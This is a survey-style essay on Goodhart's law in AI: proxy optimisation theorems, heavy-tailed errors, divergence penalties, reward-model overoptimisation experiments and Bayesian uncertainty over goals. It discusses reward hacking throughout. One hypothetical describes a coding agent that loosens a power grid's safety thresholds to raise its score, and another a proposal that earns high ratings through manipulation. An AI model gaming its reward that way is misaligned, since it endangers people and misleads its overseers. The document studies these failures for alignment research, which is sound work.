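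In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved a separate result for proxies with wrong weights. These "tradeoff proxies" rise with every feature that true utility rises with, but may exchange one feature for another at the wrong rate. The theorem applies when the attainable combinations of features form a bounded set, whose frontier consists of the states where no feature can rise without another falling. In the limit of unlimited optimisation, some tradeoff proxy will bring true utility down to a level η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility η or less.

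Having no beauty and 4.25 of happiness is on the frontier in Neth's example, so some proxy that values both features must lead there. One such proxy is 19x + y. Smaller mistakes in the weights do much less damage:

| Proxy | Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Ideal proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2x + y | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 3x + y | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 0.41 |
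| 19x + y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.39 |

Including every feature in the proxy therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but it rules out the worst ones in this example. A tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier, so it could never leave the world with neither happiness nor beauty. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst attainable state only if the set of attainable states has an unusual shape.

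They have a bleaker result about proxies that closely match true utility in tests. Suppose designers sample states at random and accept a proxy if it rarely differs from true utility by more than some small tolerance. For any such test, however strict, a model with continuously varying states has some proxy that passes but has its highest value at the worst possible state. The proxy has a very thin spike at that state, which a random sample will probably miss. The spike is a continuous version of the school's one misjudged plan in a million.

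Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy is not natural, and that they have proved only that it exists. Its probability would depend on which proxies training tends to produce. They suggest that training may favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

### Features that rise and fall together

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent can trade any feature for any other within its budget. A critic who heard Hadfield-Menell present the case accepts the first theorem but disputes this assumption. Many things that people value go together in all the easily reached states, so an agent that raises some of them will tend to raise the others too. For example, tired and hungry pupils do worse in tests, so a head teacher who cares only about scores still has a reason to see that they sleep and eat.

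The result in Neth's example changes a lot if happiness can never exceed beauty by more than 1. The agent that maximises happiness then ends with 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, and its ideal proxy loss falls from 2.39 to 0.17. The proof of the first theorem no longer works, because lowering beauty also lowers the highest happiness the agent can reach. If a more capable agent finds ways to raise happiness to 3 above beauty, it ends with 4.15 of happiness and 1.15 of beauty, and the loss rises to 1.34.

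The critic draws the same conclusion about AI. Separating things that normally go together takes skill, and it becomes harder as the proxy includes more of what people value. So for an agent of any given ability, a proxy is good enough if its error is small enough. The tolerable error shrinks as agents become more capable, but methods for teaching them what people value may also improve. The critic doesn't claim to know which will happen faster. One reply was that there are more ways for this to go badly than well, so the burden of proof is on the optimists. But counting the ways settles little without some idea of how probable each one is.

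Some reviewers had related doubts about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's set-up. One NeurIPS referee wrote that the assumptions about every feature strictly raising utility and cost were "doing a lot of work". Another objected in 2020 that no existing system could perform arbitrary tasks. General-purpose AI agents have since weakened that objection, but the model still requires an agent that can independently adjust every feature people care about.

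### How bad the outcome has to be

Even where all the assumptions hold, Actual Balance implies that the agent makes things worse, but not that it makes them much worse, because the condition depends only on how true utility ranks states. If the world starts with 3 of each and true utility is x + y, the agent loses 26% of the difference in true utility between the worst and best attainable states. Actual Balance also holds with Neth's bounded function, which ranks the states identically, but the agent then loses only about 2%.

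Compactness can imply a catastrophe only if the lower bounds are low enough and the true utility function has no lower limit. A stronger form of Actual Balance would imply one even for bounded utility. If the proxy omits a feature, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is catastrophic, the first theorem implies that the agent ends in a catastrophe. Oxygen in the air would be such a feature for an agent that could alter the atmosphere.

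The theorems describe where the agent ends up in the long run, not how quickly it gets there, and the agent in the table passes through states that are better than its starting point. The basic model also has no uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value, which preserves the theorems. But true utility then cannot distinguish an equal chance of getting two good things together or neither from an equal chance of getting one or the other alone. Both gambles have the same expected amount of each good, although people may care a great deal which one they face.

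In the model, an agent therefore causes catastrophe if it pursues a fixed proxy to the end, can trade off everything people value, and has a proxy that omits something they cannot do without. If Actual Balance replaces the last condition, it follows only that things end up worse than they were. If Minimal Balance replaces it, the agent misses the best attainable outcome but could still greatly improve on the status quo.

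## How the size of the errors and the strength of optimisation decide the outcome

In the budget model, a proxy goes wrong because it leaves out something people value. A proxy can also include everything people value but measure it inaccurately, as a teacher's rating or a quick estimate does. Researchers usually study this case by treating each option's proxy score as its true utility plus a random error. The result of maximising the score then depends on the distribution of the errors and on how strongly the agent selects for high scores.

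### The option that looks best

Suppose a head teacher compares three programmes, each truly worth 50. Her estimate of each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, so no single estimate is biased. The highest estimate will be 60 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. On average, the highest estimate is 57.5, which is 7.5 too high. With ten programmes, the average overestimate is almost the full 10.

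This is the optimiser's curse, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). It is the effect behind Goodhart's curse. An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can lower its estimates in advance.

The curse costs the head nothing here except disappointment, because the programmes are equally good. Usually they differ, and then the size of the errors matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for true utility and error that are independent of each other and both normally distributed:

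expected true utility = average true utility + (score − average score) × variance of true utility / (variance of true utility + variance of error)

If the error and the true utility have equal variance, as they did for the ten million teaching plans, each extra point of score adds half a point of true utility on average. If the variance of the error is nine times as large, each point adds a tenth. Larger errors therefore reduce the gain, but a higher score always means higher expected true utility.

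### Light and heavy tails

The gain can stop if extreme errors are common enough. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example, while normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

An invented example compares normal errors with power-law errors. At two schools, the true utilities of teaching plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each head picks at random among the plans that score above some threshold. The errors in the scores are normal at one school and follow a power law at the other. Under the power law, the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/(2(1 + x)³) for x ≥ 0, and it is just as likely to fall below −x. Both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of true utility.

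| Score above | Expected true utility, normal error | Expected true utility, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

With mild selection the two schools do about equally well. With hard selection the first school's gain keeps growing and the second school's disappears.

The outcome depends on the most likely way for a plan to reach a high score. Normal distributions fall off so fast that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A score of 8 is therefore nearly nine million times as likely to come from 4 of true utility and 4 of error as from 8 of either alone, so a plan with a very high score tends to have high true utility as well as a large error. In the second school, the chance that a plan is truly worth more than 10 is about 1 in 10²³, but the chance of an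 error above 10 is 1 in 2,662, so almost every plan that scores above 10 is an ordinary plan with a very large error.

The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states the general result. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove it in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming that error and true utility are independent and that true utility has a finite average.

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and its tail is heavier than that of true utility by more than a linear factor, expected true utility falls back to the average as the threshold rises.
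- If the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes vanishingly small compared with the chance of exceeding t, as it does for normal errors, and true utility has no upper limit, then expected true utility rises without limit.

Exponential errors are the borderline case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) combines them with a true goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stronger selection on the proxy helps at first, but past a certain point it has no further effect. If the true goal is itself heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Even a proxy with power-law errors is an excellent guide at the extremes if the goal's tail is heavier than that of the errors.

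The "catastrophe" in these titles is milder than the one in the claim about maximisers. It means that selection achieves nothing, so the head could have picked a plan at random. Selection can't do worse than a random choice while the error is independent of true utility, because a high score is then never evidence of low true utility. Whether an average option is harmless depends on the options. An average plan from a staff meeting is harmless, but an average way of rearranging the world might be disastrously close to what Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call the primordial value.

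### How selective to be

People often defend a proxy by pointing out that it correlates well with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how much selection a given correlation can justify. When the errors follow a power law and the goal has upper and lower limits, a rough rule is to accept at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the options, where r is the correlation between proxy and goal. That is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

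For normal errors, the corresponding rule allows far more optimisation. At a correlation of 0.99, the proxy remains informative until the agent is choosing roughly the top 1 in 50 billion. So two proxies with the same high correlation can stop being informative at very different levels of optimisation, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which kind of proxy one has.

Past the limit, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected options can become negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the weak form, the correlation only vanishes. The strong form arises because, under a power law, the larger the error an option needs to pass the threshold, the further past it the option tends to land. Poor options need larger errors than good ones, so the poor options that pass have higher scores on average than the good ones that pass.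 As selection gets stronger in this setting, the expected value of the goal rises, then drops sharply and ends where it would have been without any selection.

### Errors that depend on the goal

All this assumes that the error is independent of true utility, which is the weakest part of the model. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that the assumption fails in practice. Its example is an AI that proposes plans for alignment research and a person who rates them. More elaborate plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to rate accurately. There are exceptions, such as formal proofs, which may be both valuable and easy to check.

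One reviewer of the post made a stronger objection, which goes back to the problem of unfamiliar situations. An expert's rating may be a good guide to ordinary proposals, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation would get a high rating for reasons unrelated to its quality, so the error would not be random noise. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and its score depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which improves its score but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely, and this danger is the reason the error in the score is large.

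Light-tailed errors no longer guarantee a good result once the errors can depend on true utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true utility follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Plans within one standard deviation of the mean have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other plans are scored exactly. An extremely high score then almost certainly belongs to one of these middling plans. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected true utility as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better middling plans need smaller errors to reach a very high score. The gain is bounded in either case. If every plan had the larger error, the gain would be unlimited, so making the proxy more accurate for the best plans has made it worse to maximise.

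Outcomes can also be much worse than average. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's constructions, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common where the goal is worse. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which a goal that cannot be negative falls to zero. In that case, the goal falls faster when the power-law error has a lighter tail. But they found that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, the goal rises without limit even if the two are correlated, provided that the goal varies more than the error.

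El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure whose only mistake was to assume that the user's tastes were harder to shift than they were. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best version reached a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score reached only 986. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a small modelling mistake can produce errors that are neither light-tailed nor independent.

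### Measuring optimisation pressure

To compare these models with experiments, we need a number for how hard an agent optimises. The simplest is n in best-of-n sampling, which draws n options from a base distribution and keeps the one that scores highest, as in the earlier teaching-plan example.

A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the distribution of options the agent ends up choosing and the base distribution:

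KL = Σ new(x) × log(new(x) / base(x))

The sum runs over all options x. It is zero if the agent's choices follow the base distribution exactly, and grows as the agent favours options that are rare under that distribution. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence doesn't depend on what the options are. Give each option a rank u between 0 and 1, so that the median option has rank 0.5. The base distribution spreads its choices evenly over the ranks, while the winner of n draws has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. Putting these into the definition gives

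KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 2 is therefore 0.19 nats from the base distribution, the best of 1,000 is 5.9, and the best of 10 million is 15.1.

KL divergence is a limited measure of optimisation strength. An agent can drift far from the base distribution without raising its score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, produces far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing amounts of one kind of optimisation, but misleading for comparing different kinds.

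### Penalties for straying too far

Developers already use KL divergence to restrain language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. They then use the reward model as a proxy and train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that a model that stays close to familiar behaviour will produce responses that the reward model scores accurately.

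Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope can fail. If scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on divergence from that model, some policy has an expected score above the target and stays within the limit. The proof works by moving a little probability to very high scores. Suppose scores follow the power-law distribution from the school example. The chance of a score above one million is then about 5 in 10¹⁹. A policy that raises this chance to 1 in 10,000, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 100 to the expected score. Its divergence is about 0.003 nats, much less than that from taking the better of two responses. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the expected score by 100 would require a divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

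A policy like this behaves just like the original model 9,999 times in 10,000, so it is hardly any better for people when true utility is light-tailed. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit.

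Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models are heavy-tailed. One was a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the other was a medium-sized model, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might point to a heavy tail.

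Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used an automated search for sequences with unusually high scores. The best it found scored 2.24, against a base level of 0.33, and Llama would almost never have written it. Using that sequence 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama's usual output and raise the average score by only about 0.02, a much smaller gain per nat than ordinary selection gives. The search found nothing like the theorem's enormous scores at little divergence. This evidence is limited, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and the tests measured the tails of the scores, so the tails of the errors can only be inferred.

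### Rise and fall in trained models

Gao and colleagues had already found that true utility does not keep rising as developers optimise harder, which it would if errors were light-tailed and independent. Measuring people's real preferences at every stage would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

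The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. This curve peaks where d is a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. Because the divergence is the square of d, the whole gain would disappear at four times the divergence at the peak, if the curve kept its shape.

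Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, which is mild evidence against the worry that bigger models exploit a proxy sooner. A KL penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

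If reward models have light tails, the fall in the gold score needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true utility. Responses that exploit the reward model may have features that people actively dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavier tails than the open ones. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but it does show that true utility and error were not both normal and independent. If they had been, the gold score could not have declined as the proxy score rose.

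*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality, the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic. Long responses often earn undeserved credit, but discouraging them did not remove the decline in quality. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025) for related failures when a trained model chooses its answers by best-of-n sampling.

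One remedy is to stop optimising before the true reward can drop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious rule for doing this. The rule prevented a drop in every test, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, the ordinary pattern of behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commuting times as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

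They found this pattern in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy broke the correlation and made the true outcome worse.

Their remedy replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (new(x) − base(x))² / base(x) over all x. They apply it to the situations an agent gets into as well as the actions it takes. Squaring makes the penalty very large for turning a nearly impossible event into a merely rare one. The policy whose KL divergence was 0.003 nats in the power-law example has a chi-squared divergence of about 20 billion.

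This gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about tails or independence. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has a standard deviation of 1. Moving to a new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

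true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, uses the same factor √(1 − r²) to set the strength of the penalty. The weaker the correlation, the closer the agent has to stay to the base policy.

Best-of-n sampling shows how far the guarantee reaches. Its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If proxy scores are normally distributed, the guaranteed true gain, in standard deviations, is:

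| Correlation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | none | none |
| 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.53 | 0.09 |

A better proxy allows more optimisation before the guarantee stops holding, but it does eventually stop. The agent may still do well beyond that point, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

In experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues got better true outcomes in every environment by penalising an agent when the situations it reached diverged from those its base policy reached. The standard penalty, on actions alone, was hard to tune in some environments, where it either failed to prevent reward hacking or prevented any real improvement. The chi-squared version of their penalty was less sensitive to its exact strength than the KL version. The method depends on a base policy that already behaves tolerably, since the agent is not allowed to make any situation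 vastly more common than it was under that policy.

### Severe failure as the default

*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a much bleaker conclusion from the tail theorems. It calls the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, but human preferences are complex, so the error can grow in many directions. Nobody can measure the error's tail, because nobody can write down the true goal. Nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand either, so the paper calls for a limit on optimisation.

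There are good reasons for caution, but the paper's inference from an unknown tail to a probably heavy one is weak. Complexity alone does not make errors heavy-tailed, since the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution. The few measurements, on small reward models, found light tails. In the models with independent errors, a heavy tail can at worst cancel the benefit of selection. Selection does real harm only if the errors are largest where the outcomes are worst, so the paper needs evidence about that relationship more than about tails.

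People can sometimes find the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues predicted their curve well beyond the data they had used to choose it, because they had a gold standard to check against. There would be no such check for an AI system whose plans people cannot evaluate, so the argument is most convincing for these systems, which are its main concern.

### From trained models to an ideal maximiser

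The experiments show that a learned proxy can start to mislead under modest optimisation pressure, even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This suggests that Goodhart's law is a concern even for systems well short of superintelligence. The experiments also show that better proxies postpone the decline, so improving a proxy seems useful.

The curves are much weaker evidence about an agent that really does maximise. The best of 60,000 responses is about 10 nats from the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring sequence so unlikely that a policy that always produced it would be about 1,340 nats away, and an ideal maximiser would produce the highest-scoring sequence of all, however improbable. No experiment has tested the curves anywhere near that far, and they cannot hold indefinitely, because the best-of-n curve eventually predicts gold scores below any limit, even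 for a gold standard that has a lowest possible score.

Trained systems do not maximise their training objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons: a network can represent only some functions, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution. A language model that produces nonsense to get a high score from its reward model has done little damage, because it controls little. Whether a more capable system would do harm depends on what its highest-scoring options are, which we cannot learn from a falling score in a text experiment.

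Marklund and colleagues call their theorem about the region in between Goldilocks' law. It covers an agent that weighs its proxy against the KL divergence from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. Suppose there is a limit on how much information the proxy can carry about the true reward. However small that limit is, as long as it is above zero, some proxy within it lets the agent do better than those policies at some level of optimisation pressure, provided that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem gives no way to find that level, which may be low.

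## Whether uncertainty about the goal protects the maximiser

The agents in all these models treat a single proxy as if it were certainly right. The main reply to the claim about proxy maximisers is that an agent could allow for the chance that its goal is wrong. Its designers would give it many candidate utility functions, each with a weight, the probability that this function is the true one. The agent would then maximise the weighted average:

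average utility of an outcome = Σ weight × candidate utility

The agent sums over all the candidates and changes the weights as it learns more about what people want. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes this as one way to model an agent that learns its values, and credits Dewey (2011) with suggesting that machine learning could teach an agent moral facts as well as ordinary ones.

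### Five known variables and a thousand possible ones

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that ordinary expected utility maximisation can work well if the utility function accounts for everything the designers know, including what they know they are missing. His example has 1,005 variables that people might care about, all of which start at zero and cannot go lower. People certainly care about 5 of them and also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to divide among the variables. Returns diminish, and investing 200 in a variable raises it to about 14, which fits a square-root rule.

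An agent that maximises only the 5 known variables puts 200 into each and nothing into the rest. Armstrong's alternative goal is the average of all 105 variables that matter. The agent cannot calculate this average, but it can calculate the average's expected value, which gives each known variable full weight and each unknown one a tenth of that.

Diminishing returns then make the agent spread its investment across the variables. Under the square-root rule, the gain from investing one more unit in a variable is inversely proportional to the variable's current level. The agent does best when the last unit invested in each variable brings the same expected gain, so a variable with a tenth of the weight ends up at a tenth of the level. If returns were linear, the agent would still put everything into the known variables, because a unit invested there would always be worth ten times as much as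 one invested elsewhere.

Armstrong thought that even the average was too risky a goal, because losing one crucial thing can ruin an otherwise good world. When he made some of the unknown variables very hard to raise, the agent left them barely above zero. He therefore tried making the goal the lowest of the 105 variables that matter. When only a few variables are hard to raise, the agent mostly bets that people care about none of them. With 40, the chance that people care about none is about 1.4%, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

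If none of the variables is especially expensive, the square-root rule gives these results:

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected lowest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Uncertainty makes the agent much safer here, even though it has no new information about which variables matter. That information would still help more, because an agent that knew the right 105 variables could raise each of them to 3.1.

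### When the agent knows only that its proxy is wrong

The agent in this example knows a lot about how its proxy might be wrong. But in the symmetric case from *All I know is Goodhart*, where every pattern of errors is as likely as its mirror image, the errors cancel and the agent maximises its proxy as if it had no doubts. Armstrong wrote that post to show how much changes when the agent learns one more fact.

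He uses the example of a nail factory whose true goal is nails and whose proxy is straight pieces of metal. The mirror image of the true goal is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. People worry about Goodhart's law because they expect true goals to resemble the first kind of function and not the second. So Armstrong adds the fact that maximising the proxy leads to lower true utility than some default policy. If the error is true utility minus proxy utility, it follows that

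error at the default − error at the proxy's maximum > proxy utility at its maximum − proxy utility at the default

The right-hand side is the whole proxy gain, which cannot be negative. The errors no longer cancel, and in general the agent no longer maximises the proxy alone. The restriction also becomes stronger as the agent becomes more capable, because it can then achieve a larger proxy gain.

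One commenter doubted that this fact helps much by itself. Suppose the default scores 0, policy A scores 100 and policy B scores 99. An agent that learns that A is worse than the default will choose B, unless it has reason to think the errors in their scores are related. Someone replying to the comment conceded that a single bit of information cannot do much.

### A mixture of wrong functions

Abram Demski raised broader objections in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He first argues that averaging several slightly wrong functions produces another slightly wrong function. Once the agent has learned all it can, the weights stop changing and the average becomes a fixed proxy. Demski allows that the average may be closer to the truth than any one candidate and so survive more optimisation. But he considers this a difference of degree, and expects the average to fail about as badly under enough optimisation.

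Experiments on language models support him. Developers sometimes average the scores of several reward models, which amounts to maximising a mixture with equal weights. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that such ensembles reduce reward hacking, especially when their members have differed since the earliest stage of training. Some hacks still worked on every member because all the reward models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned school mathematics from several evaluators' verdicts, without seeing the correct answers. Its accuracy rose at first and later fell while its reward kept climbing, as it did with a single evaluator.

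Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. If J evaluators each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators reduce the variance to 60% of a single evaluator's, and adding more can never reduce it below 50%. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the best of K options is at most √(2 × variance × log K), apart from a constant offset that does not affect the choice. Halving the variance lets the agent search 10,000 options instead of 100 with the same bound. This is a real benefit, but it is the difference of degree that Demski described.

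An agent cannot find the error its evaluators share by checking where they disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that the scores stay the same if any amount is added to an option's true quality and subtracted from every evaluator's error. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can show how much of a score is true quality and how much is shared error.

### Correcting the scores in advance

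A defender of the reply can say that an agent which represents its uncertainty properly would not take high scores at face value. It would apply the standard correction for the optimiser's curse. The agent starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how good options usually are, and treats each score as evidence. It then adjusts each score towards the prior average, with the largest adjustments for unreliable scores.

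Suppose a head teacher estimates that plan A is worth 12, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and that plan B is worth 150, with an error whose standard deviation is 100. Everything is normally distributed and the average plan is worth 0. The corrected estimates depend on how much she believes plans vary:

| Standard deviation of plans in the prior | Plan A, corrected | Plan B, corrected | Choice |
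|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 | A |
| 100 | 12.0 | 75 | B |

If 10 is the right figure, the correction stops her from choosing plan B. A head who wrongly believes the figure is 100 will choose plan B, expect 75 from it, and get 1.5 on average.

Demski had earlier written that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew the claim because it assumes that the prior is correct. He thinks an agent needs calibration, meaning estimates that are not systematically too high or too low at any level. If the options that a calibrated learner rated above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it would start lowering such estimates. Bayesian updating does not guarantee this correction if the prior is wrong. The agent may repeatedly see its estimates prove too high and still not lower them, because none of its hypotheses is about its own tendency to overestimate.

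Calibration also has limits, because it comes from experience with many similar cases, while a maximiser looks for options unlike any it has seen. One reader asked why overestimates matter if the option with the highest score is still the best. Demski agreed that lowering every score by the same rule changes no decision. But an agent sometimes has to decide whether to give something up to keep a whole class of options open, and it will give up too much if it overrates that class.

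In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, found that maximising expected utility is always the right policy for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about true utility. This can mean avoiding the actions with the highest proxy scores. In one of the team's models, the typical size of the proxy's error varies greatly from action to action. Very high scores in that model are almost entirely error, so the best actions have scores close to the average.

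A real agent has only an estimate of these ideal beliefs, and the true utility it achieves can be very sensitive to its prior. The estimate is a proxy for the ideal beliefs, so Goodhart's law applies to the beliefs too. The team doubted that adding more layers of uncertainty would help, since the estimate should already contain everything the agent knows. Its best guess was that the prior must include everything designers know about where proxies break down, even basic rules such as not killing people.

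### Values that are not on the list

Strong guarantees for Bayesian learning usually depend on realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Demski thinks this is unrealistic, because an agent is a small part of the world and cannot hold a complete model of it.

Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. A run of heads makes the agent nearly certain of 60%, a later run of tails makes it nearly certain of 40%, and it keeps switching however long it watches. An agent that learned human values by weighing a set of hypotheses that didn't include the right one could be just as confident and unstable.

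Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realisability, meaning that the true utility function must be among the candidates. He proposed to ensure this by defining the true utility function as the output of a certain process for working out people's preferences, and by making the set of candidates so large that it must include that output. Demski still preferred methods that work even when the true function is not among the candidates, partly because people do not exactly have utility functions.

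In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong conceded that the problem always remains if the agent misses a key variable. An agent whose candidate utility functions mention only economic output and human survival will never care about happiness, whatever weights it gives them. Putting a variable in the wrong category is also dangerous. If the agent believes that something people cannot do without is just one good thing among many, it may trade all of it away.

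Other mistakes do little harm. If the agent in Armstrong's first model believes that 80 of the 1,000 unknown variables matter when the right number is 100, the average of the variables that matter drops only from 1.17 to 1.16. Designers can therefore be vague about how many things people value, as long as they don't leave out important ones.

One of Demski's readers suggested a weaker condition. The true utility function need not be on the list if every plan it rules out is also ruled out by at least one candidate on the list. This seems easier to achieve, but an agent that maximises the average across candidates can still choose a plan that one of them rules out.

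### Paperclips and staples

Even when the true utility function is on the list, the agent can choose an option that the function rates at the bottom. Suppose every candidate function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An option that gives the true function 1 and all the others 0 averages 0.4. The agent will instead choose an option that does the reverse, because it averages 0.6. Demski concluded that the true function needs a weight above one half to guarantee it any consideration. With a weight of 0.6, for example, an option that leaves true utility at 0 can score no more than 0.4, so the agent will always prefer the truly best option to it.

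In the discussion under the post, Demski gave the example of an agent that puts 50% on a utility function that counts paperclips and 50% on one that counts staples. If paperclips and staples take the same resources to make, turning all its resources into paperclips has the same expected utility as any division between the two, so the agent has no reason to make some of each. If the weights move to 51% on paperclips and 49% on staples, the agent will make only paperclips.

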